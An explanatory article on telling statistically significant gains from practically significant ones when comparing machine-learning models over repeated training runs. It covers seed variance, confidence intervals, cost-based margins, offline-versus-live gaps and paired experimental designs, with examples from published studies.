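# Statistical and practical significance when comparing machine-learning models across repeated training runs

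## Training runs, random seeds and two meanings of significance

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does well on example data. To find out whether a new model improves on an old one, developers compare their scores on test examples not used to train either one. Training involves chance, so the same recipe gives a somewhat different score each time developers run it, and a small gain may be luck. A gain may also be real but too small to justify the cost of running the better model.

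Suppose model B is a candidate to replace model A, which is already in use. B's gain over A is statistically significant when run-to-run noise would be unlikely to produce it if the true difference were zero. It is practically significant when it is large enough to change the decision about which model to use. Neither property implies the other. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) includes a rule to consider both, and gives a sensible reason: an analyst who knows which models perform about equally well can choose the most convenient one.

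### Why two runs of one recipe differ

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one trained model and its score. The procedure sets the model's initial weights at random and shuffles the training examples. It draws these random choices from a generator, and one starting number, the seed, determines the generator's entire output. Changing only the seed therefore gives different initial weights and a different data order.

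These effects persist because each update depends on the current weights and training examples, so runs that start with different weights tend to end with different weights. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, point out that some of these final weights perform worse than others on new data. One published system for finding names in text scored between 89.88 and 91.00 depending on the seed.

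Changing only the starting weights or only the data order can make final results vary nearly as much as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for a small language model, with five runs per condition. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did.

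The spread varies a good deal from case to case. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found accuracy mostly consistent, with only two of the fifty runs standing out as outliers. The runs agreed much less about individual questions, so two runs can earn the same score while getting different questions right. Their answers to multiple-choice tests matched at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

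In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave existing language models further training so that they would reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed. For several weeks they blamed their training data and built five more datasets to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect they had attributed to data or recipe. Three runs are few, and they think an occasional collapse is more likely than regular variation between seeds, but either would undermine a comparison based on one run per recipe.

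### A trained model and the method that made it

"Which is better, A or B?" is ambiguous because A and B can each be a trained model or a training method. A training method is a procedure that produces a different trained model, meaning a fixed set of weights, for each random seed.

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, builds on a taxonomy from 1998 to distinguish comparing predictors from comparing learning algorithms. A predictor takes an input and returns a prediction; a learning algorithm takes a dataset and returns a predictor. Williams's example is a classifier that looks for malaria parasites in red blood cells. A hospital choosing between two finished classifiers needs to compare predictors. The uncertainty in that comparison comes from the finite set of test cells, and retraining is irrelevant because the hospital wouldn't install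 the new classifiers. A group that plans to retrain as new data arrive, or wants to recommend its learning algorithm to others, needs to compare algorithms, and one trained classifier from each is weak evidence for that. Williams adds a third question, which learning algorithm does better across many tasks, and answering it requires a sample of tasks as well as runs.

The natural way to summarize a method's performance is its average score over seeds. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, adopted this average after noticing that most findings about BERT, a widely used language model, came from a single published trained model. They trained BERT 25 times to find out which findings held for the training procedure rather than just that one model. On most tasks the original model scored within the range of the new ones. It beat all 25 on one task and scored below all of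 them on another, though differences in the training setup may explain part of that. Averaging over seeds on one fixed training set is narrower than Williams's average for learning algorithms, which also covers fresh training sets.

Reimers and Gurevych showed that two trained models can differ significantly even when the same method produced both. For each of seven language tasks, they trained one network 100,000 times with different seeds, split the results at random into two halves, and treated the halves as rival methods. They then compared single runs from each half using a standard significance test, with a threshold meant to limit false positives to 5%. The test found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of comparisons, depending on the task. In the worst case, two runs of the same network scored 9 points apart.

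The test correctly detected that these two particular files differed on the test sentences. That difference came from the seed, so it is a mistake to credit it to the recipe.

The same mistake can also appear as a miscount of the data. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a million observations. The student has only one observation of the experiment, made up of a million measurements. Likewise, one training run scored on 10,000 test examples is a single data point about the method. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, therefore treat the run as the experimental unit and split the noise in its score into test-item noise and seed noise. A larger test set reduces test-item noise, which comes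 from the finite set of examples, but only more training runs reduce seed noise.

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Let the scores of *n* runs be *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Their mean x̄ estimates the method's average score. Their standard deviation *s* measures how far single runs typically fall from that mean:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The standard error, s/√n, measures how far the mean is likely to be from the true mean. More runs do not make training less random, so the standard deviation stays roughly the same. The standard error shrinks, however, and quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves it.

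A confidence interval for the mean is x̄ ± t* · s/√n, where s/√n is the standard error. The multiplier t* comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are few runs, because *s* is then a rough estimate. For a 95% interval, t* is 2.26 with ten runs and 4.30 with three.

The three Greek runs have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so the standard error is 4.4/√3, or about 2.5. Multiplying by 4.30 gives a margin of 10.9, so the 95% interval runs from about 63 to 85, which is too wide to be of much use. The formula also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which a training recipe prone to collapse may not produce.

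The 95% describes the procedure; if many researchers computed 95% confidence intervals from valid experiments, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or does not, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also more usefully describe the interval as all the possible true values that a test at the 5% level would not reject.

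To compare two methods, the developer can train them in pairs, with one run of A and one of B sharing the same seed or another source of randomness, and take the per-pair difference, B's score minus A's. With *d̄* for the mean of those differences and *s* now for their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

which is the mean gain counted in standard errors. The p-value is the probability of a *t* at least this far from zero if the true difference were zero. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation assumes more than a zero difference. It also assumes, for instance, that nobody chose the analysis for the result it gave.

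People misread p-values so often that the American Statistical Association (ASA) took the unusual step of issuing a formal statement, which appears with its history in Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*. It has six principles:

1. P-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
2. They do not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
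3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a business decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Proper inference requires full reporting, including the analyses that came to nothing.
5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.
6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of evidence for or against a hypothesis.

The fifth principle follows from the formula for *t*. Suppose B beats A by 0.1 percentage points on average, and the per-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Then *t* = 0.2√n, where n is the number of pairs. For this same 0.1-point gain, the p-value is about 0.54 with 10 pairs (*t* = 0.63), just under 0.05 with 100 pairs (*t* = 2.0), and below 0.0001 with 400 pairs (*t* = 4.0).

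This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. As runs accumulate, *d̄* settles near the true difference and *s* near a constant, so *t* grows with √n and passes any threshold unless the true difference is exactly zero. Two different recipes will hardly ever have exactly equal averages, so with enough runs a statistically significant result is almost certain, and it mostly reflects how many runs the developer was able to do.

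Low noise, like a large number of runs, can make a tiny difference statistically significant. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) deals with methods that estimate a model's accuracy from few labelled examples. When such a method has very low variance, an error of 0.001 can yield a p-value under 0.001, so the test rejects the method even though it is adequate for any practical purpose.

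The opposite mistake is to treat a large p-value from two or three runs as evidence that A and B are equal. With so few runs, noise could hide a worthwhile gain.

Training in statistics does little to prevent people from confusing statistical significance with practical importance. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics. In one study, 35% of 418 academic psychologists agreed that a statistically significant result implies an important effect. In another, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students thought that statistical significance guarantees clinical importance.

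### Reading a result against zero and a margin

A confidence interval gives information that the p-value leaves out, but to use that information, the reader has to compare the interval with a margin as well as with zero. The margin, written δ, is the smallest difference that would change the decision. The developer sets it before the runs, based on what an extra point of accuracy is worth. The table uses a margin of 1 percentage point, purely for illustration.

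| 95% interval for B's gain (points) | Position | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 2.3 | Above the margin | Reliable and large enough |
| 0.3 to 1.7 | Above zero, across the margin | Reliable, but perhaps too small |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Between zero and the margin | Reliable and too small |
| −0.6 to 2.4 | Across both zero and the margin | Possibly large, unproven |
| −0.3 to 0.4 | Across zero, within 1 point either way | Negligible |

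A test against zero groups these results badly. The results with intervals of 0.2 to 0.8 and 1.3 to 2.3 are both significant, but only the second justifies paying more for B. Neither −0.6 to 2.4 nor −0.3 to 0.4 is significant, but a developer who gets the second interval can stop, while the first is too wide to show much.

Yadav (2026) reports a negligible effect in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, which tests whether image classifiers small enough to run on a cheap chip become more accurate if they are trained on computer-rendered pictures before real photographs. An earlier study with a much larger model implied a gain of about 1.6 points. With all the real photographs available, Yadav's main model gained 0.31 points, which was not detectably different from zero. The whole interval lay below 1.6, so the result also rules out the expected gain, which is a stronger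 finding than failing to detect one.

The average gain alone cannot place a result in the table. Knopov and Shvai revisit an experiment in which two methods differed by less than 0.006 on a measure of detection quality that runs up to 1, with a margin of 0.01. That looks like a tie. But the experiment had two runs per method, and the interval around the small difference still reached past the margin, so the result was undecided. (Knopov and Shvai use a 90% interval for this purpose; the 95% intervals in the table are a little stricter.)

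Medical researchers encountered differences that were reliable but too small to matter before machine-learning researchers did. Drug trials often test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a clinically important margin. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, object that current practice lets a new drug's maker claim superiority even when the drug's advantage is smaller than that margin. Since the standard drug is then not meaningfully inferior, they would call the new drug statistically better but not clinically superior. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes the reverse case, in which a treatment is demonstrably worse than the standard but within the margin, as unlikely except in very large trials. A team that can retrain a small model hundreds of times can get confidence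 intervals as narrow as those from a very large trial.

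## Deciding how large a gain would matter

The 1-point margin in the table above was only an illustration. A developer choosing between A and B needs to know how much better B must be to justify replacing A. That depends on prices and expected usage, and the developer can work it out without training anything.

The margin, meaning the smallest gain that would matter, is best chosen before the runs, because afterwards it is easy to find one that gives the desired answer. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights) over 25 pairs of runs of a language model. On one test, the first setting led by 0.84 points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The result was undecided because the top of the interval was 0.01 points above their margin of 1 point. If they had picked the margin after seeing this result, they could have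 declared the two settings equivalent with a margin of 1.1 points, or announced a gain large enough to matter with a margin of 0.6. The arithmetic would have been correct either way. They insist that the margin must come first, but admit that in the earlier experiment that prompted their work, Knopov adopted it while analysing the results.

### The break-even gain

Suppose B will handle N requests before another model replaces it. Each request costs c more with B than with A, and the switch costs S once, for engineering time and fresh testing. Each error that B avoids is worth v. If B's accuracy is higher by g, written as a fraction, B avoids gN errors. Those are worth gNv, and B costs cN + S more than A, so the switch pays when

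gNv > cN + S

Dividing by Nv gives the smallest gain that pays, which is the margin:

δ = (c + S/N) / v

Suppose B costs $0.0005 more per request and avoiding an error saves $0.10, perhaps because a clerk paid $18 an hour spends 20 seconds correcting each one. If switching is free, δ = 0.0005/0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. A gain of 0.4 points would lose money, no matter how many training runs confirmed it.

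Now add a switching cost of $20,000. The margin then depends on how many requests share that cost:

| Requests B will handle | Switching cost per request | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0.002 | 2.5 |
| 40 million | $0.0005 | 1.0 |
| 100 million | $0.0002 | 0.7 |
| 1 billion | $0.00002 | 0.52 |

Suppose B's true gain is 1 point. At 10 million requests, the avoided errors are worth $10,000, but B costs an extra $25,000. At a billion requests, they are worth $1 million and B costs an extra $520,000. The same gain therefore justifies switching to B only at the higher volume.

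The least certain number in the formula is usually v, because developers can read c off a bill but often have to guess what an error costs. If the true figure is between 5 and 20 cents, then with free switching δ is between 1 point and 0.25. This uncertainty doesn't matter if B's gain is 3 points or 0.1, since both are outside that range. If the gain is about 0.5 points, more training runs won't show whether it is large enough to matter, and the developer would do better to work on finding out what errors cost.

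Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a spam filter that deletes a genuine message does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through. Williams recommends giving false positives and false negatives different losses where this matters. Each run's score is then its average cost of errors in dollars per request, and the margin is c + S/N in the same units.

If B costs no more to run and nothing to adopt, δ is zero and any real gain is worth taking. Over a billion requests, even a gain of 0.05 points avoids 500,000 errors, worth $50,000 at the prices above. Knopov and Shvai's two learning rates produce models that cost the same to run, so a developer choosing between them should take the one that led by 0.84 points, whether or not the two count as equivalent within 1 point.

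If B is cheaper than A, the margin δ is negative. A saving of $0.0002 per request gives δ = −0.2 points, so B can be up to 0.2 points worse and still be the better choice. Showing that B is within this margin requires a non-inferiority test.

### What a percentage point is worth

Williams gives 1 point of accuracy as an example of a difference that a developer might treat as no difference, but qualifies this in a footnote. Raising accuracy from 95% to 96% cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, removing a fifth of the errors. Raising it from 75% to 76% removes one error in 25, and Williams considers this gain much less important.

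The break-even formula gives an extra point of accuracy the same value at any starting accuracy, because each point avoids one error per hundred requests and each error costs 10 cents. This is right if a clerk corrects every mistake. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors and going from 75% to 76% removes a twenty-fifth, but both save the same amount of clerk time.

Williams's view is right when the value of an avoided error depends on how many errors remain. If a task needs ten correct answers in a row and mistakes are independent, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time at 95% accuracy per answer and 66% of the time at 96%. Going from 75% to 76% raises the success rate only from 5.6% to 6.4%, so an extra point per answer is worth about eight times as much at the higher level. Similarly, a gain that lowers the error rate enough for a company to stop checking every output by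 hand is worth far more than the gains before it.

In such cases the developer should score the whole task, or whatever else people pay for, and set the margin on that score.

### Substitutes for a reasoned margin

Researchers who publish a new training method usually have no customers and no price for an error, so they often choose the smallest gain that would matter on some other basis.

A threshold for a meaningful gain can be based on the size of past improvements. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the average improvement on paperswithcode.com, a website that tracked published results, with σ, the standard deviation of scores in their own experiments. The fitted threshold was 1.9952σ, which they call reasonable, though they concede that any threshold can be arbitrary. In simulations with 50 data splits per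 method, a test that required the average gain to exceed this threshold accepted false improvements less than 5% of the time but missed about 90% of the improvements they counted as meaningful. They attribute the misses to the threshold and recommend a different criterion, the probability that one method outperforms the other in a single run.

A deeper problem with using past improvements as a yardstick is that they reflect what researchers managed to publish, which has no fixed relation to how large a gain would matter to users. Some were probably also luck, since several looked non-significant when Bouthillier and colleagues compared published gains with their estimate of the noise. Comparing a new result with past improvements is still useful for judging whether it is unusually large for its field.

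Another substitute is the smallest difference that the experiment could detect. Daniël Lakens, who wrote a widely used introduction to equivalence tests, allows it as a fallback when no better bound is available. Knopov and Shvai reject it, rightly if the result will guide a decision, because it depends on the compute budget rather than on how large a gain would matter. If per-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the smallest average gain that reaches significance is 1.24 points with three pairs, 0.36 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred. A developer can still use the detectable difference to see in advance that ten pairs are too few for a margin of 0.2 points.

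#### Margins in units of noise

Standardised effect sizes are another common choice. The best known is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation:

d = d̄ / s

The standardized effect size is the *t* statistic without the factor of √n, so it doesn't grow as runs accumulate. Cohen called 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and researchers in many fields have used these labels since.

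The labels cannot tell a developer whether to switch, because *s* measures how much scores vary and has nothing to do with what errors cost. Consider two candidates at the prices above, with no switching cost. One gains 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, so d is 1.0 and the effect is "large". Its avoided errors are worth $0.0001 per request, a fifth of the extra running cost. The other gains 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 6, so d is 0.2 and the effect is "small", but the gain is worth $0.0012 per request, more than twice the extra cost. (Six points is a realistic spread. Knopov and Shvai found a standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs on one small language benchmark.)

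Changes to the experiment also change d. Scoring each run on more test examples reduces test-item noise, so *s* falls and d rises, even though B has not improved.

An effect-size label can be a poor guide to practical importance, as one of Williams's worked examples shows. Two classifiers had to judge from video data whether a mouse was visible, and Williams compared them on the log score, the logarithm of the probability a model gave the correct answer. Logistic regression beat a support vector machine with a d of 0.53 (a medium effect) and a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. But the outputs of support vector machines are not well calibrated as probabilities. After Williams rescaled the outputs of all the classifiers to correct this, the data were no longer enough to establish a practical difference in either direction. The medium effect had come largely from poor calibration, which one simple extra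 step corrects.

The same objection applies to a default that Bayesian analysts use. Instead of a margin, they set a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences that they treat as no difference. When the metric is hard to interpret, a standard choice is ±0.1*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. This is half of Cohen's "small" effect. If *s* is 0.5 points, the region is ±0.05 points, a tenth of the 0.5-point margin derived from prices. The two would match only if *s* happened to be 5 points.

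There is a case for this default, though, with metrics such as the log score. Nobody knows how much a gain of 0.02 in log score matters, so a researcher forced to name a margin would have to make one up, possibly after seeing the results. The ±0.1*s* rule removes that freedom. It also gives comparable answers for metrics on different scales, and because *s* is the standard deviation rather than the standard error, the region stays about the same width as data accumulate. The rule guards against calling a trivial difference a discovery, and a methods paper often needs no more than that.

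Before settling for a default minimum gain, a developer should check whether the metric can be converted into costs. Knopov and Shvai's detection experiment used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC has no direct cost attached, but once the developer sets the detector's threshold for raising an alarm, they can count the false alarms and missed cases in the test data, both of which have costs. If this conversion is impossible, a judgement with a stated reason is better than a default, because readers can disagree with the reason. Knopov and Shvai, for example, judged a gain of under 0.01 in AUROC too small to justify the extra implementation and tuning work that the newer method required.

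### From a benchmark gain to a live one

The break-even formula assumes that every error avoided on the test set is also avoided in use. Companies can check this assumption with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new model and compares their behavior.

The best-known older evidence is Booking.com's account of about 150 customer-facing machine-learning applications. Dozens of the travel company's teams built them and validated them in randomised trials, according to MLOps Community's *Learning from 150 Successful ML-enabled Products at Booking.com*. The summary *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) includes the lesson that model performance and business performance are different things. One of the company's explanations, reported in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, is saturation, where a better model adds no business value past a certain point. This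 corresponds to v falling towards zero in the formula.

More recent reports describe other kinds of failure. At Pinterest, Cheng, Wang and colleagues built new models to predict which advertisements would lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. These had 20–45% lower error offline, yet advertisers' cost per action was flat or slightly worse, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*. Cheng and colleagues ruled out mistakes in the offline evaluation, then found that some of the data the models had learned to rely on was missing in live use. Parts of the system were also running different versions of the same model. Fixing these problems closed most of the gap between the models they had tested and those they were serving. Even then, a better model didn't always lower advertisers' costs, because later stages of the advertising system limited its effect.

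*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft replaced two of the models behind Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, with a single model. Offline, accuracy on multi-line completions rose from 75.9% to 82.3%. In a live test, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and the amount of suggested code they accepted and still kept after 30 seconds fell by 13%. The live result doesn't cleanly reverse the offline one, because the offline test compared the new model with only one of the older models, while the live test compared it with both working together. But it shows how a developer can measure a gain against the wrong baseline. The team then changed how the editor displayed the same model's suggestions, and dismissals fell to 10% below the old system's, though that improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for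 the number of metrics tested.

Offline scores can predict live results well when they measure nearly the same thing. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of systems that rank Amazon's search results. In the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference in purchases, offline metrics based on recorded purchases picked the live winner 94–97% of the time, whereas metrics based on estimated purchase probabilities did so 66–78% of the time. These percentages measure agreement about which system is better, but setting a margin also requires knowing how much better it is.

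A developer with a record of past launches can estimate the share r of an offline gain that typically carries over after launch. B then needs an offline gain of δ/r, so with r = 0.5, the 0.5-point margin becomes 1 point. (The A-and-B example keeps δ at 0.5 points, with r = 1 and free switching.) If r is near zero, no offline gain justifies the switch, and the developer needs a different metric. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) looked for such metrics at the online retailer OTTO. They used one model to serve several groups of users, each with a different balance of offline metrics, and checked which metrics moved with clicks and sales.

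An r estimated from small upgrades may be a poor guide when a company replaces a small model with a much larger one. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) scored candidate models for an AI assistant at Meta offline, using a classifier that predicts whether a user will soon return, and compared the scores with engagement in live experiments. The raw score gave a confident prediction in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons, while a version calibrated on earlier experiments never did. All 31 mistakes were among the 35 comparisons in which the candidate and the current model belonged to different capability tiers, and the correction came mainly from including the tier in the calibration. Calibration had no clear benefit in the 78 comparisons within a tier. Engagement is also only a stand-in for value, since a user may return because the first answer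 was wrong.

Teams often use an offline comparison only to decide whether B gets a live test. Li and colleagues' live tests took seven days each and could compare only a handful of the candidates that teams wanted to try. Places were therefore limited, but wasting one would do much less harm than adopting the wrong model, so the margin for entering a live test can be lower than the margin for replacing A. Microsoft's team tested 24 candidates live and shipped two.

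## Choosing which randomness to vary and whether to pair the runs

Once the margin is fixed (0.5 points for B at the prices above), the developer has to decide, before training anything, which random choices to redraw from one run to the next and whether a run of B should share any of them with a run of A. Redrawing a choice makes the measured gain of B over A an average over that choice. Sharing a choice between A and B doesn't change that average, but it makes the estimate more or less precise.

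### The sources of variation

The seed accounts for only part of the randomness in a comparison. These are the usual sources:

| Source | What changes | Can A and B share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The random values that the weights have before training | Only if the two networks have the same shape |
| Data order | The sequence in which training visits the examples | Yes |
| Augmentation | Random edits to training examples, such as cropping or flipping a picture | Yes, if both use the same edits |
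| Dropout | Which parts of the network training switches off at each step | Only if the two networks have the same shape |
| Training sample | Which examples the developer happened to collect | Yes |
| Test sample | Which examples the developer scores the models on | Yes |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings, such as the learning rate, a partly random search picks | No, since each model needs its own settings |
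| Hardware | The order in which parallel processors add numbers, which affects rounding | The machine type, but not the rounding |

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of randomness separately on five tasks: classifying small images, labelling photographs pixel by pixel, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source inside training, they ran 200 seeds while holding every other source fixed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set from the full dataset with replacement and tested on the examples left out of the draw. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods.

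Resampling the data caused the most variation. Starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as data order and, on average, hyperparameter search. For the BERT tasks, though, every run began from the same published model, and only the small final layer started with random weights.

Knopov and Shvai measured how much variance that shortcut can miss. Using 125 BERT models from the MultiBERTs collection, they separated the variance due to pre-training (the long first stage on general text) from the variance due to fine-tuning (the short second stage on the task). The pre-training seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two tasks and 13% on a third. They conclude that a run has to include every random stage that the compared methods would repeat.

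The ranking is the same, though on weaker evidence, for the medical model in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026). The standard deviation of its score was 0.005 across 20 data orders and 0.012 across only three data splits. With a different scheme for ordering the data, the standard deviation across splits rose to 0.031, so the two sources of variation interact.

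### Why fixing a source makes the average worse

Holding a source of randomness fixed makes the runs agree more closely, partly because they all share the same fixed choice. This can make the comparison look more precise than it is. If all runs share one set of hyperparameters that happens to suit B, every run is biased toward B, and averaging the runs doesn't remove that bias.

Bouthillier and colleagues express this as a formula. Let V be the variance of one run's score when some source stays fixed, and let q be the correlation between runs that the shared choice creates. The variance of the average of k runs is then

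V/k + qV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, this approaches qV instead of zero. With q = 0.25, for example, 100 runs are about as informative as four independent ones.

The ideal experiment would redo everything for each run, including the hyperparameter search. In one study, 100 such runs took 1,070 hours of computing, while searching once and redrawing everything else for each run took 21 hours. The shorter method was much better than the common practice of changing only the starting weights, with which 100 runs were at best as precise as two ideal runs. With the shorter method, 100 runs matched the precision of anywhere from two to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task.

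Developers sometimes fix a source of randomness without meaning to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which tests a change to models that read both pictures and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but was never passed to the data shuffler, so all three runs in each group saw the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats its standard deviations as a lower bound. Bouthillier and colleagues found many such bugs by testing each source with five seeds, five times per seed, and checking that the same seed always gave the same result.

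### Measurements inside one training recipe

The most detailed recent breakdown is for image generators. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) scores them with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, so lower is better. These generators learn by removing random noise from pictures, and training draws new noise at every step, which adds a source of randomness to the usual list. The table gives the standard deviation of FID between training runs, with 24 or 25 runs per row and an average FID of about 35.

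| What changed between runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order and training noise | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Nothing except hardware rounding | 0.047 |

If the three sources acted independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with all three would be √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) = 0.50. The measured value is 0.438, so their effects overlap. The small language model in *Pre-training under infinite compute* showed far more overlap. In both cases, varying only one source understates the total noise, and adding the separately measured variances overstates it.

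Generators also draw random noise each time they make a picture, and many papers report an error bar from repeating only that step. Dufour and colleagues found that retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from one trained model. Scoring one model many times therefore gives a small error bar that leaves out most of the uncertainty about the recipe.

The evidence on hardware is mixed. In the last row of the table, the runs' final weights differed by about 5–6%, but FID barely changed. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026), however, cites work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software effects alone changed a classifier's accuracy by up to 2.9%, and its accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. One likely reason for the different findings is that FID describes a whole set of pictures, so it can stay the same when individual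 pictures change. Removing hardware noise entirely is difficult and rarely necessary. But the developer should avoid training every A on one type of processor and every B on another, because a hardware effect would then look like a difference between the models.

The amount of noise depends on the model too. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments on image classifiers and forecasting models, each with 100 seeds on a fixed data split. When they compared forecasting models of different sizes, the smaller model had the smaller standard deviation in 111 of 138 cases, but size made no consistent difference among the classifiers. Many sets of forecasting scores were also clearly not bell-shaped, with some runs far worse than the rest. In Dufour and colleagues' experiments, the spread stayed near 1–2% of the average score across four sizes of one model family. A noise estimate may carry over within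 a family, but using one from a different kind of model is risky.

Which sources of randomness to vary depends on what the company will redo in practice. If it plans to retrain B every month on new data, the training sample should change between runs. If it will also search for new hyperparameters each month, each run should include its own search. A company that will train once on a fixed dataset can vary only the seed.

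### What more runs cannot average away

Suppose the developer trains n pairs of runs and scores them all on the same m test items. Two quantities determine how far the average gain may be from the true one. The run variance, σ_run², is the variance of the per-pair difference from one pair to the next on that test set. The item variance, σ_item², describes how much B's advantage differs between test items. For each item, take the probability that a run of B gets it right, subtract the probability that a run of A does, and compute the variance of the result across items. Then

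Var(d̄) = σ_run²/n + σ_item²/m

The item term does not contain n, so extra runs leave it unchanged. Suppose that on 3% of all possible questions B is reliably right and A is reliably wrong, on 2% the reverse is true, and on the rest neither has an advantage. B's true gain is 1 point. A test set of 10,000 questions would contain, on average, 300 that favour B and 200 that favour A, but a particular test set might contain 320 and 190. Because every run uses the same questions, B's average gain on that test set would approach 1.3 points as runs are added.

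In this example σ_item² is 0.05 − 0.01² ≈ 0.05. If the per-pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the average gain, in points, is:

| Pairs of runs | 10,000 test items | 40,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Collecting four times as many test items and keeping 10 pairs of runs helps more than going from 10 pairs to 1,000 on the smaller test set.

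Knopov and Shvai point out that someone who asks only which method does better on this particular benchmark can drop the item term. A developer choosing a model for future requests has to keep it, because those requests will include questions outside the test set. Even the full formula assumes that the test items are a random sample of those requests. If the test items come from a different kind of customer, adding more runs or more items of the same kind won't correct the error.

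The item term is easy to overestimate. If A and B were scored on separate test sets, with accuracies of 90% and 91%, the item variance could be as high as 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, over three times the 0.05 above. Scoring both on the same items cancels the effect of questions that are easy or hard for both. Knopov and Shvai found a similar overestimate in a sentence-classification task, where 82% of the items were classified correctly in all 25 runs of BERT. The usual formula for a single accuracy score, p(1 − p)/m, gave 3.6 times the variance they observed between runs, because it includes variance from changing the test items, and every run used the same ones.

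When new test items are too expensive, the developer can reuse the existing data by splitting it into training and test parts several times. Splits of one dataset share examples, so their scores are correlated, and the variance of the average approaches a floor, as in the formula for fixed sources above. A standard approximation suggests that, with a fifth of the data held out for testing, five splits bring the variance within a factor of two of that floor. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) found in experiments that additional splits kept helping for longer than this approximation suggests. After 20 splits, the noise from the finite test set was as low as that of a single split with a test set up to about 11 times larger.

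Each split needs its own training run, which can also use new starting weights and a new data order, so varying all three takes no more runs than varying one. Because the splits overlap, a standard error computed as if they were independent will be too small.

### How pairing changes the variance

Let the scores of A and B within a pair have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is ρσ_Aσ_B. Averaging n independent pairs divides by n, so

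Var(d̄) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

This is the run variance for a given test set, and σ_run² is the part in brackets. If the runs are unrelated, ρ = 0 and the last term disappears. If both models have standard deviation σ, the formula simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.5 then halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. A correlation of −0.4 raises it by 40%.

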